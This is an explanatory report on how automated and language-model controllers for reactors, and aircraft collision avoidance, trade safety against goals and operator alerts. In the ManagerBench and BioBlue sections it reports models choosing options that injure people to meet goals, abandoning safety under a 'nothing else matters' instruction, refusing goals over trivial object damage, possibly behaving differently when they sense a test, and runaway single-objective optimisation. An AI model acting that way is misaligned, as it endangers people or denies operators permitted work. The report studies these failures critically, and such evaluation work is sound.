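The second program, called a reference governor, predicts how the plant would respond to the agent's target and changes the target if that response would break a limit. Dave, Lee and colleagues developed the governor at Argonne National Laboratory for a reactor of the same type and described it in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022).

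| Aim | Where it enters | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Requested power | Agent's reward | The agent can fall short at a cost |
| Pump wear and maintenance | Agent's reward | The agent can accept more wear at a cost |
| Minimum pump health | Maintenance policy | Score above 0.2, where a new pump scores 1 |
| Flow through the primary pump | Governor | At least 720 kg per second |
| Flow through the secondary pump | Governor | At least 1,000 kg per second |
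| Temperature of salt leaving the heat exchanger on the secondary side | Governor | At most 890 K (617°C) |

The agent can't exceed the governor's limits, even to earn more from the grid. But, as with any fixed limit, a plan that peaks at 889 K is as acceptable as one that peaks at 850 K. NAMAC would rank the 850 K plan higher, even if it produced much less power.

### Approved plans that broke the limits

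Lim and colleagues simulated a year of operation that began in January with worn pumps. After a month, the agent shut the plant down for maintenance on both pumps, and the plant restarted on 1 March. In March and April the governor held the power below the agent's target. The digital twin's estimate of reactor power stayed within 1% of the value in the detailed simulation.

These results show that the parts work together, but not that the agent made good trade-offs. The researchers did not compare its costs with those of a simpler plan, such as servicing the pumps at fixed intervals. A grid operator would want that comparison to judge whether losing the plant for a month was justified.

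The limits were also less firm than the table suggests. In one example, the governor adjusted the power to keep the salt below its maximum temperature, but the salt still exceeded it in the detailed simulation. The governor uses a faster, simplified model, which had underestimated brief temperature swings while the power was changing. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a model built to be accurate on average is not reliable enough for operating close to a limit. The agent also learned from a reduced version of the same model, so an error in that model can affect both the agent and the governor.

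The digital twin became more accurate during later changes in power when it received data about every four minutes instead of every hour. The more frequent data increased the computing time for a 3.5-hour simulation from 45 to 47 seconds.

The researchers also suggest adding a buffer to each limit. For example, if the simplified model can underestimate the temperature by 3 K, the governor could enforce a limit of 887 K instead of 890 K. The plant would then have to reduce power whenever the predicted peak fell between 887 K and 890 K. A larger buffer would prevent more violations but lose more power, so somebody would again have to decide how much power to give up for safety, even though the temperature limit is not part of the reward.

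### Abnormal events and the operators' workload

In another test, Lim and colleagues simulated a fault in the steam generator that sent hotter salt back to the heat exchanger. The original digital twin could not detect the fault because it measured only the reactor's power, which the control system was keeping on target. The researchers prepared the system for this kind of fault by adding a measurement of the flow through the secondary pump and retraining the model on similar changes in temperature.

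The salt exceeded its temperature limit when the fault began, about 12.5 hours into the test. The governor changed the power level in response at hour 13, but the salt went over the limit several more times because the governor's model still underestimated its temperature. The learning agent played no part in this response because it makes decisions only once a month.

Most reinforcement learning for reactors deals with normal operation. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which learned controllers followed changes in power more closely than conventional controllers with fixed settings. In these studies, success means a small gap between actual and requested power. Lim and colleagues discuss a 2024 agent by Hao and colleagues that schedules pump maintenance in a lead-cooled reactor. The agent maximises profit while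 keeping other measurements within safety thresholds.

A controller for Purdue University's research reactor comes closer to NAMAC. In a March presentation, Chatzidakis (2026) explains that fixed rules first restrict the actions it can consider, and a neural network then forecasts the effect of each. The controller rules out any action that would break a safety constraint. It scores the rest with fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth instead of yes or no, and chooses the action with the highest score. The evaluation covered normal power changes, noisy sensors and small false shifts in the readings, like those a cyberattack might cause. Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such programs perform.

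None of these descriptions lists the operators' workload as an objective. A controller that acts on its own probably relieves operators of routine adjustments, but it still has to tell someone when it detects a fault, and an adviser like NAMAC requires an operator's attention for every recommendation. If the score has no term for that attention, a program that interrupts the crew every minute can score as well as one that interrupts them once a day.

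*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault detector for the Purdue reactor. The detector compares each measurement with a prediction, squares the difference and divides it by the variance expected from normal noise. It raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. The paper's example threshold of 3.84 gives a false alarm on 5% of normal checks, so false alarms can add up quickly.

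At one check per second, a 5% false alarm rate would produce 180 false alarms an hour. EEMUA's target for normal operation is fewer than six alarms of any kind per hour. Raising the threshold to 10.83 would reduce the false alarms to about 3.6 an hour, but the detector would then miss more small deviations. Theos and colleagues allow for a higher threshold and for combining the alarms into a rate over time, so an operator need not see each one. However, the 5% figure is a common statistical convention and is not based on how many alarms a crew can handle.

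They estimate elsewhere that people can take in only about 10 bits of information per second, and give this as a reason for adding a language-model assistant to the display. The assistant may make information easier to find, but it does not limit how often the system interrupts operators.

### What has run on a real reactor

PUR-1, Purdue's low-power teaching and research reactor, is the first in the United States licensed to use fully digital controls. *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, an Idaho National Laboratory press release of 13 July 2026, reports that a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. In September, Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) described such a test at Purdue as a US first.

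The system in the July announcement connected the reactor in Indiana to computers in Idaho through a cloud service in Virginia. It calculated how to move an auxiliary rod, which changes the power slightly, and nobody at the site had to move a control rod by hand. The team first used an automatic control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model. According to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026), the purpose was to keep the reactor steady by minimising small fluctuations.

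PUR-1's own safety systems remained in full control throughout. This arrangement is stronger than the governor in the 2025 simulation because the safety systems are separate from the experimental controller and work even if its model is wrong. Theos and colleagues describe a similar separation in Purdue's digital twin. Data can leave the reactor's control system but commands cannot enter it, so the digital twin can move only a test rod with its own motor.

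Working with real equipment also exposed problems that NAMAC's simulation had left out. The sensor that measured the test rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects, so the Purdue researchers had to move it and smooth its readings. They couldn't pause the reactor while the computers worked. Each calculation had to finish within one second, and encrypted communication used about 0.39 seconds of that. The main calculations met the deadline, but a three-dimensional display of the reactor core was sometimes late.

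The digital twin then ran as an aid to operators while the reactor twice went from zero to 10% power, up to 65%, and back to zero. Its power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. The 2025 controller's error of under 1% came from comparing one simulation with another, which is a much easier test.

The remote-control test had a single objective, steady power, so the controller never had to balance competing aims. The July accounts mention no equipment faults or operator alerts. PUR-1 could not have reproduced the earlier dilemmas because its coolant circulates naturally, without a main pump that could fail or wear out, and it generates no electricity to sell. The effect on workload is also unknown. Purdue's operators did not have to move the rods, but they presumably still had to supervise the reactor, and neither account reports how much attention that took.

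## Language-model agents in nuclear monitoring

The controllers in the previous section rank their options with rules that an engineer can read to work out the program's trade-offs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes instructions and plant data as text and replies in text. Its priorities come partly from the instructions and partly from its training, and usually neither specifies how many needless alerts to accept to avoid one missed fault. Researchers therefore have to infer the model's trade-offs from its behaviour in tests.

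### A Korean agent that raises its own alerts

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute first built an agent that turned an operator's typed commands into steps on a reactor simulator. It ran only when someone gave it a command, so it could not warn anyone about a fault. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) describes its successor, which monitors the plant and contacts the operator without being prompted. The new agent is intended for fleets of small reactors, where one team in a central control room may oversee several at once.

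The new agent works in five steps:

- Detection: a separate program, the detection server, reads signals such as reactor power and control-rod position. It has two rules. One applies when a rod called C is at 70 steps or lower, the other when neutron power is at 100% or higher.
- Alert: the server sends the agent a structured message with the rule, the signal, its current value and the threshold.
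- Plan: the language model summarises the problem for the operator and proposes actions, with a reason for each. The plan also lists risks and ways to undo the actions.
- Approval: the operator replies in ordinary language, and the agent classifies the reply as approval, refusal or a question.
- Execution: after approval, another part of the agent carries out the plan, using only a fixed set of tools.

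The two thresholds, which the researchers set by hand, determine when the system alerts, rather than the language model. They therefore set the balance between misses and false alarms. A reactor at full power runs at about 100%, so ordinary fluctuations could trigger the power rule repeatedly unless someone raised the limit or added a delay or deadband.

Only plans that begin with an alert need approval. If an operator types a command, the resulting plan runs without approval. This saves the operator a confirmation, but nobody checks whether the model interpreted the command correctly.

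### Twenty successful runs

Han and colleagues tested the agent on a simulator with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model. In one scenario they lowered rod C to 69 steps, and the agent moved it back to 80 after approval. In the other they raised neutron power to 102%, and the agent reduced it to about 90%. They ran each scenario ten times.

All 20 runs met the criteria for success, which were an alert, a report to the operator, no action before approval, the planned actions after approval and a closed incident. The results show that the agent reliably waited for permission in these two situations. Even if the runs were a random sample of incidents, 20 successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. The runs were closer to repeats of two incidents, because the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

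The researchers did not measure false alarms or alert burden. Every run contained a condition that should have triggered an alert, so a false alarm could not occur. They also did not report how long the operator took to read each report, how demanding the work was, or what the agent's choices cost. Returning to 99% power would have satisfied the rule, and going down to 90% gave up another 9% of full output for a larger margin, but the researchers did not compare the two.

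The prototype handles one incident at a time, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that it may delay or miss a new alert while acting on an earlier one. At Three Mile Island, an agent handling the stuck relief valve might not have reported the closed valves on the backup water supply.

The prototype also has no separate step for checking that its actions worked. The plan describes how to verify the result, but the program closes the incident without automatically rereading the signals. NAMAC, the adviser for a sodium-cooled reactor, did have such a check.

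The researchers plan to give each reactor its own agent, with a supervising agent to prioritise alerts across the fleet. They intend to measure operators' workload and the time to the first action at each reactor. If one operator oversaw six reactors and the EEMUA target of less than one alarm every ten minutes applied to all of them combined, each reactor would have to average less than one alarm an hour. Each alert from this agent also takes more effort than an ordinary alarm, because the operator has to read a plan, judge it and reply.

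### Estimating the operator's mental load

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Tsinghua University to try to account for the operator's workload. The system estimates how hard the operator's task is and how likely a mistake is, then uses these estimates to limit what the agent may do.

It combines four kinds of information:

- Plant data: a neural network uses 33 measurements to identify the event that started the trouble.
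- Procedures: a program converts the written instructions into the clicks they require on the control-room screens.
- Time: a simulated operator carries out those clicks. It uses ACT-R, a computer model of human perception, memory and movement.
- Conditions: a language model assesses circumstances that make mistakes more likely, such as time pressure, using a method from the NRC.

The simulated operator estimates how long a task will take. The system assumes that actual times vary around this estimate in a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on the slow side, with a shape parameter of 0.28. If the median time is 10 minutes, an operator with 15 minutes available would run out of time in about 7% of cases, and one with 20 minutes in less than 1%. The system separately estimates the chance of a mistake in thinking.

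A component called the Governance Safety Gate combines the two probabilities with the estimated workload and signs of confusion to estimate the risk of the proposed action. If the risk is low, the agent may help the operator find the right screen. If the risk is above a preset margin, the agent may only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the action. The margin determines how independently the agent can act, but the paper gives no value for it and does not explain how a plant should choose one.

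The gate also limits the agent's authority more directly than it limits interruptions. When it detects an overloaded operator, it gives them an explanation to read and a request to approve. The threshold for sending an alert should rise when operators are busy, as the earlier calculation with false-alarm losses showed. NuHF-Claw has the workload estimate needed for such a rule, but the published design does not use it to postpone less important messages.

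Speed may also be a problem, because the language model can take up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency water flow within the first five minutes of the accident, so an assessment that slow would have left them little time to reconsider.

### An average that hides an overloaded operator

The researchers tested NuHF-Claw on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a gas-cooled design in which two reactors are managed from one control room. Graduate students in nuclear science worked through a shutdown procedure, with a reward for speed to create pressure. The paper reports three participants in one place and six in another. Six seems more likely, because each participant spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task and the study produced about three hours of data, while three people could have produced two hours at most.

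The system estimated the workload of three operator roles on scales from 0 to 100:

| Role | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Physical demand | Frustration | Performance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 95 | **55.83** |
| Operator 2 | 70 | 20 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 80 | **33.33** |
| Operator 3 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | **36.67** |

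Each overall score is the equally weighted average of the six ratings, with performance reversed so that performing well lowers the score. This average can hide extreme ratings. Operator 1 has the maximum ratings for mental demand, time pressure and effort, but low physical demand, low frustration and good performance bring the overall score down to about 56. A gate that reacted only to overall scores above 60 would treat this operator as having spare capacity. A separate limit on time pressure would avoid this problem.

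Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted task times closely matched the recorded cursor movements and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates. They give an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. These results are useful evidence for the simulated operator, but students under time pressure may behave differently from licensed operators.

The evidence for the gate is much weaker. The researchers conclude that it can restrain unsafe recommendations, but they do not report how many recommendations it blocked, how many of those were unsafe, or how often it intervened needlessly. They also did not compare people working with and without the system. A gate can miss a hazard or intervene needlessly, just as an alarm can, so it needs the same measurements.

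### Explaining a diagnosis in plain language

Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States in which a diagnostic program called PRO-AID finds the fault and a language model only explains it.

PRO-AID compares live measurements with a simulation of the plant working normally. When they differ, it calculates a probability for each fault that could explain the difference. A second program sets out the reasoning in a fixed structure and limits the language model to statements that the data and physical models support. The language model then describes the fault in ordinary words, and operators can ask it follow-up questions. In a test at an Argonne facility for components of sodium-cooled reactors, the system identified a faulty sensor and explained the problem.

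Explanations like these could make each alert quicker to check without changing the number of alerts. The earlier studies suggested that false alarms do the most harm when people cannot check them quickly. Unlike a probability alone, an explanation that one thermometer's reading is inconsistent with the heat balance of the whole loop shows the operator where to look.

However, the restriction only makes the explanation match the diagnosis. If PRO-AID ranks the wrong fault first, the language model will explain that fault clearly, and operators may find the explanation harder to doubt than a flashing alarm tile. Enlit World describes one successful diagnosis but gives no measurements of how operators responded. A more informative test would include wrong diagnoses and count how often operators rejected them.

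### What US plants use in late 2026

Most US nuclear plants now have some form of AI, but the widely adopted products help staff find and write documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI for their operations during the year and that most had accepted.

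One of the main products is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants available since August. One answers questions about regulations and industry guidance, and the other searches reports of past events by meaning as well as keyword. Atomic Canyon trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. Companies including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot.

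NEI Magazine adds that NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check. The company's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026) that the aim was to help workers do more without replacing them.

An earlier product from the same company has been at the Diablo Canyon plant in California since late 2024. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported a manager's estimate that staff there spent about 15,000 hours a year searching records, roughly the working time of seven or eight full-time employees. The manager called the product a "copilot" and said explicitly that it was not a decision-maker. Lauderdale told the reporters there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant at that time.

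His position has changed little since. In *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he predicts that people will remain involved in running nuclear plants for a very long time. The article also covers Nuclearn, a competitor with more than 65 US partners, whose software helps plants search databases and prepare regulatory filings. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are also adding AI to operator-training simulators, where a mistake could teach someone a bad habit but could not operate equipment in a plant.

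None of these products is an autonomous monitor connected to plant control. The automatic power control at Purdue's research reactor was connected, but that was an experiment.

A document assistant that waits for questions adds no alerts, but it can miss problems that nobody asks about. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a good search tool could have found the earlier cases of stuck relief valves for an engineer there who asked about the valve. It would have been much less useful in the first few minutes of the accident, when nobody knew to ask about the valve.

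Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which it planned to start piloting later in 2026. The assistant would bring the company's software closer to diagnosing faults, so a wrong answer could affect what a plant repairs or leaves running.

### Achieving a goal against avoiding harm

The nuclear prototypes have had too little testing to show how a language model weighs safety against its other goals. Researchers have studied this more systematically in other settings. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,440 management scenarios in fields such as healthcare, farming and construction. Each scenario gave the model a goal, a measure of success and two options.

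In 1,428 scenarios, the option that achieved the goal harmed people. In one, a model that manages a farm can get a better harvest only by accepting an increase in minor injuries to workers. In the other 1,012, the successful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A well-balanced model should give up the goal in the first group and achieve it in the second.

The researchers used three language models to write the scenarios, and 25 people rated samples for harm and realism. Scenarios involving harm to people averaged 4.0 out of 5 for realism, and those involving harm to objects averaged 3.4. Many scenarios also put pressure on the model being tested. For example, competitors already used the harmful option, or the company might shut the model down if it missed its target.

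The table gives percentages, except for the combined score, which runs from 0 to 100. For the last column, the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters".

| Model | Avoided harm to people | Achieved the goal when only objects were at risk | Combined score | Avoided harm to people after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7 | 98 | 13 | 1 |
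| Qwen-3-32B | 21 | 97 | 34 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 97 | 61 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 85 | 67 | 1 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 89 | 42 | 57 | 79 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87 | 44 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 13 | 23 | 90 |

No model did well on both measures. The Qwen models nearly always pursued the goal, while Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave it up even when only furniture was at risk. In a control room, an agent like the Qwen models might keep a damaged plant running, while one like Claude Sonnet 4 might recommend a shutdown over trivial damage.

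The combined score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either measure is low. It weights the two measures equally, so GPT-4o scores slightly higher than GPT-5 even though GPT-4o chose to harm people more than four times as often. A plant would probably weight them differently, and the weights affect which model ranks first. If avoiding harm to people counted for four-fifths of the harmonic mean, GPT-5 with high effort would come first with 73, and Gemini would drop from 67 to 60.

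When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful to people, the models' ratings were broadly similar to those of human judges, so failing to recognise harm does not explain the low scores. The researchers conclude that the models have the wrong priorities. That is a reasonable reading, although some answers showed awareness of a possible test, which may have led the models to choose differently than they would in real use.

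When the instruction that "nothing else matters" was added, Gemini's harm avoidance fell from 56% to 1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 96% to 90%. These results are harder to interpret, because a model that puts the goal above everything else is following its instructions. But someone who writes such a sentence to make an agent more diligent probably does not mean that it may injure people. With some models, a careless sentence in a plant's instructions could therefore override most of the caution instilled by training.

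All of the models avoided harm more often when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models were more likely to cause harm when the benefit was 50% instead of 10%. The size of the benefit made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Keeping two objectives in balance

Each ManagerBench scenario ends after one choice, but a monitoring agent makes decisions for as long as the plant runs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether models keep to their objectives over 100 consecutive decisions. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran four tests, ten times each:

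- harvesting a resource without preventing it from growing back
- keeping one quantity close to a target despite random changes
- keeping two quantities close to their targets at the same time
- dividing up to 10 units per step between two objectives, each of which brings smaller rewards the more the model already has of it.

The models received their current state and rewards as text after every step. Both managed a single target well. In the harvesting test, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, and GPT-4o mini too little.

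The serious failures occurred when the model had two objectives. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their target of 100 for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity, although it was already too high, and finished 227 above the target. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts and finished 10,978 above the target.

The models also abandoned one of the objectives when they had to divide a limited supply. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, but from the eleventh step on it gave all 10 units to the first objective. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. If the value of each objective rose with the square root of its total, one more unit for the second objective would have been worth about 2.6 times as much as one more for the first.

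Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. Explicitly telling the models to balance the objectives helped a great deal but did not eliminate the problem. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini gave everything to the second objective from the sixth step on.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current state. Training may also have combined objectives in a weighted sum, which often makes it optimal to put everything into one of them. For example, if every unit of either objective is worth the same, a split of 10 and 0 is as good as 5 and 5. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Some runs went well to the end, but the researchers published selected runs without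 overall failure rates, so it is unclear how common the failures are.

### How far the tests apply to a control room

Both sets of results are for models released before 2026. Simhi and colleagues ran their evaluations in August and September 2025, and the February 2026 revision of *BioBlue* still covers only the two small models. Newer models may do much better, so the scores are a poor guide to how an agent built today would behave. The tests are still useful because a plant could run them on any model it was considering.

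ManagerBench's tasks also differ from plant monitoring in that none involve nuclear power and its prompts describe what each option will do. A monitoring agent has to act on uncertain signs of a fault. It can also ask for another reading or send someone to look, whereas ManagerBench allows only two answers.

The long runs are closer to a monitor's work, though still short. An agent that checks the plant once a minute makes 720 decisions in a 12-hour shift, and several of the published failures began within the first 70. A monitor would stay silent at nearly every check. If models do tend to copy their recent actions, hundreds of checks without an alert could make an agent less likely to report a real fault, although neither study tested this.

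A designer can reduce that danger by keeping detection outside the language model, as the Korean researchers did. Their thresholds would still trigger alerts on the thousandth check, even if the model's behaviour had changed. Starting each check with a fresh history would also prevent the model from copying its earlier responses, but the agent would lose count of the alerts it had sent. An ordinary program could keep that count and give it to the model at each check.

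A closer test would run the complete agent through whole simulated shifts, most without a serious fault and some with two faults at once. The researchers would need to count misses, false alarms and the minutes operators spent reading the agent's messages, as well as record whether it asked for permission.

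## ACAS X: collision risk against pilot alerts in aircraft

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Like a nuclear monitor, it has to catch a rare danger without sending too many alerts. Engineers have tested its newest version, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), on millions of simulated encounters, whereas the Korean reactor agent had 20 test runs. They also gave each alert an explicit penalty and adjusted the penalties until the system behaved acceptably.

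Congress made the older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) mandatory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS extends the paths of the two aircraft in straight lines to estimate how soon and how closely they will pass. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and chooses the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough separation.

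Many further rules allow for noisy sensors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody could still justify some of these rules, and that correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects on others. TCAS also sends many needless alerts. More than 80% occur during normal operations, often when two aircraft are deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically.

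In 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began formal research on a replacement. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, took a different approach to the logic, in which its engineers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how heavily to penalise each bad event, and a computer works out the best instruction for every situation.

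### A cost for each event

*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) lists the costs used in a development version of ACAS X. The worst event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The last column of the table is calculated from these costs.

| Event | Cost | Number that cost as much as one near collision |
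|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| Telling pilots to climb or descend faster | 0.009 | 111 |
| Reversing an instruction, such as from climb to descend | 0.008 | 125 |
| Sending an alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Weakening an instruction | 0.001 | 1,000 |

With these penalties, the system will send up to 400 alerts to prevent one near collision. Telling pilots to change their climb or descent rate adds a further penalty of 0.01 if the aircraft are already more than 500 feet apart in height, which lowers the limit to 80 alerts. A mild instruction such as "do not climb" earns a reward of 0.0001.

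ACAS X therefore minimises a weighted sum within an MDP, the step-by-step decision model described earlier. Some of its costs are infinite, which makes them constraints. For example, the system may not issue any instruction below about 1,000 feet. When two equipped aircraft choose the same direction at the same moment, one has priority, and an infinite cost prevents the other from keeping its conflicting instruction.

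### Computing the table

The model describes each situation with five variables: the difference in height between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until a potential near collision, and the instruction now in force. Asmar and Kochenderfer divide these into 31, 25, 25, 41 and 19 values, which gives about 15 million combinations, or states.

The computer finds the cheapest action for each state by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards:

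J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_(k−1)(s′)]

Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum covers every possible next state. Because the costs with k − 1 steps left are already known, the computer doesn't have to list complete flight paths, which outnumber the particles in the universe. For an earlier version with about 10 million states, the whole calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

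This example uses the costs in the table and hypothetical probabilities. Another aircraft is approaching at almost the same height, and the system can either wait five seconds or tell the pilots to climb now.

The calculation starts with the later decision. Suppose the aircraft are still on a collision course after five seconds:

- Staying silent leaves a 5% chance of a near collision, so it costs 0.05.
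- Sending an alert costs 0.0025 and leaves a 0.6% chance of a near collision, for a total of 0.0085.

The system would therefore send the alert, and 0.0085 becomes the cost of reaching that state. It can now compare the two options it has at the start:

- Climbing now costs 0.0025 for the alert. A 10% chance of having to reverse the instruction adds 0.0008, and a 0.1% chance of a near collision adds 0.001, for a total of 0.0043.
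- Waiting leads to a collision course 30% of the time, and otherwise the aircraft pass safely. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.0085, or 0.00255.

Waiting has the lower expected cost. It raises the chance of a near collision from 0.1% to 0.18%, but the pilots avoid an alert 70% of the time. If alerts and reversals had no cost, the system would tell the pilots to climb at once. With the costs in the table, it would do so only if the chance of staying on a collision course were above about 51%.

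According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, delays of this kind surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS, which has no such delays. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, waiting a few seconds can show which will end up higher, and an instruction sent too early may have to be reversed.

In flight, the system updates its estimates once a second. Because the sensors are imperfect, it keeps a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a probability, and averages the cost of each action over them. The table has to store costs rather than instructions because instructions such as "climb" and "descend" can't be averaged. The system then adds costs that depend on recent events. For example, it adds 0.05 for a reversal within ten seconds of the previous instruction, about six times the reversal's cost in the table.

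### Nine versions in fifteen months

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team chose the costs. Over fifteen months, they produced nine versions of the logic. They simulated each one and compared it with TCAS on safety, disruption to normal flights and acceptability to pilots. They then ranked the behaviour they wanted to change, and a tuning team adjusted the relevant costs or added new ones.

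The safety tests used millions of encounters generated from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. Disruption was measured by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around 21 busy airport areas.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| Risk ratio | TCAS | Final ACAS X version | Reported reduction |
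|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions caused by the system | 1.62% | 0.809% | 50.2% |
| Near collisions the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% | 66.0% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% | 58.9% |

Out of 1,000 encounters that would have been near collisions without any system, about 36 near collisions would remain with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. About half of those 15 would be new ones that the system itself had caused. (The 1.90% is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which would fit both the total and the 66% reduction.)

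Disruptive alerts, which tell pilots to climb or descend, fell by 28%. The fall in all alerts is less certain, because it is 59% in the abstract and summary table but 50% in the text of the results. The table's breakdown fits 59% better, with falls of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. If those three groups cover all the aircraft, the overall fall must be at least 52%. Reversals fell by 65% according to the table and 68% according to the text.

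The choice of recorded encounters probably favoured ACAS X. TCAS had issued an alert in all of them, so they could show which TCAS alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not whether ACAS X would issue new alerts in encounters where TCAS gave none. The team also used separate models of particular flight procedures, which could reveal new alerts.

The version assessed in 2012 had already sent 2,783 more alerts than TCAS in encounters during approaches to parallel runways. The model used to build the table did not include pilots who deliberately fly side by side, so the engineers developed a separate table for parallel approaches.

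### Fewer alerts, but more disruptive ones

The first three versions sent fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more instructions to climb or descend. This happened because the penalty for starting an alert did not depend on how far the instruction would take the aircraft from its current path. Once an alert was worth sending, a gentle instruction had little advantage over a stronger one.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 500 feet a minute. Telling the pilots to climb at 1,500 feet a minute leaves a 0.001 probability of a near collision, and telling them to level off leaves 0.002. Adding the alert cost of 0.0025 to each gives 0.0035 for climbing and 0.0045 for levelling off, so the computer chooses the climb.

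Holland and colleagues corrected this by adding a penalty that rises with the difference between the instruction and the aircraft's current vertical speed. They also raised the general penalty for an alert. If the new term were 0.001 for each 1,000 feet a minute of change, it would add 0.002 to the climb and 0.0005 to the level-off. The totals would be 0.0055 for the climb and 0.005 for the level-off, so the computer would select the level-off. Pilots often intend to level off anyway, so this instruction disrupts them much less.

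The first version also issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its instructions ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for a second one.

A drawback of ACAS X's gentler first instructions was that it had to strengthen them later 6% more often than TCAS did. TCAS tends to start with a strong instruction and then weaken it. In the recorded encounters, it weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

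### What the costs mean

The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. The final version met that standard on the main measures except strengthenings, so it came close to Pareto-dominating TCAS. An airline could therefore prefer ACAS X without deciding how many alerts it would accept to prevent one near collision.

The designers still had to decide how to divide the improvement between safety and fewer alerts, and they did so by judging the system's behaviour. Asmar and Kochenderfer write that they chose the costs "after several iterations of tuning the logic". Nobody asked passengers what they would pay for a lower risk or measured how much an alert harms a pilot's work.

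The costs make little sense as estimates of real harm. Suppose one near collision in ten became a collision that killed 100 people. At $9 million per life, the value the NRC has used, the expected loss from each near collision would be $90 million, and each alert would cost $225,000. Few airlines would pay that to avoid one needless instruction to level off. Some of the costs were plainly set to control the system's behavior. For example, the designers gave a forbidden change of instruction a cost of 1, the same as a near collision, to rule it out.

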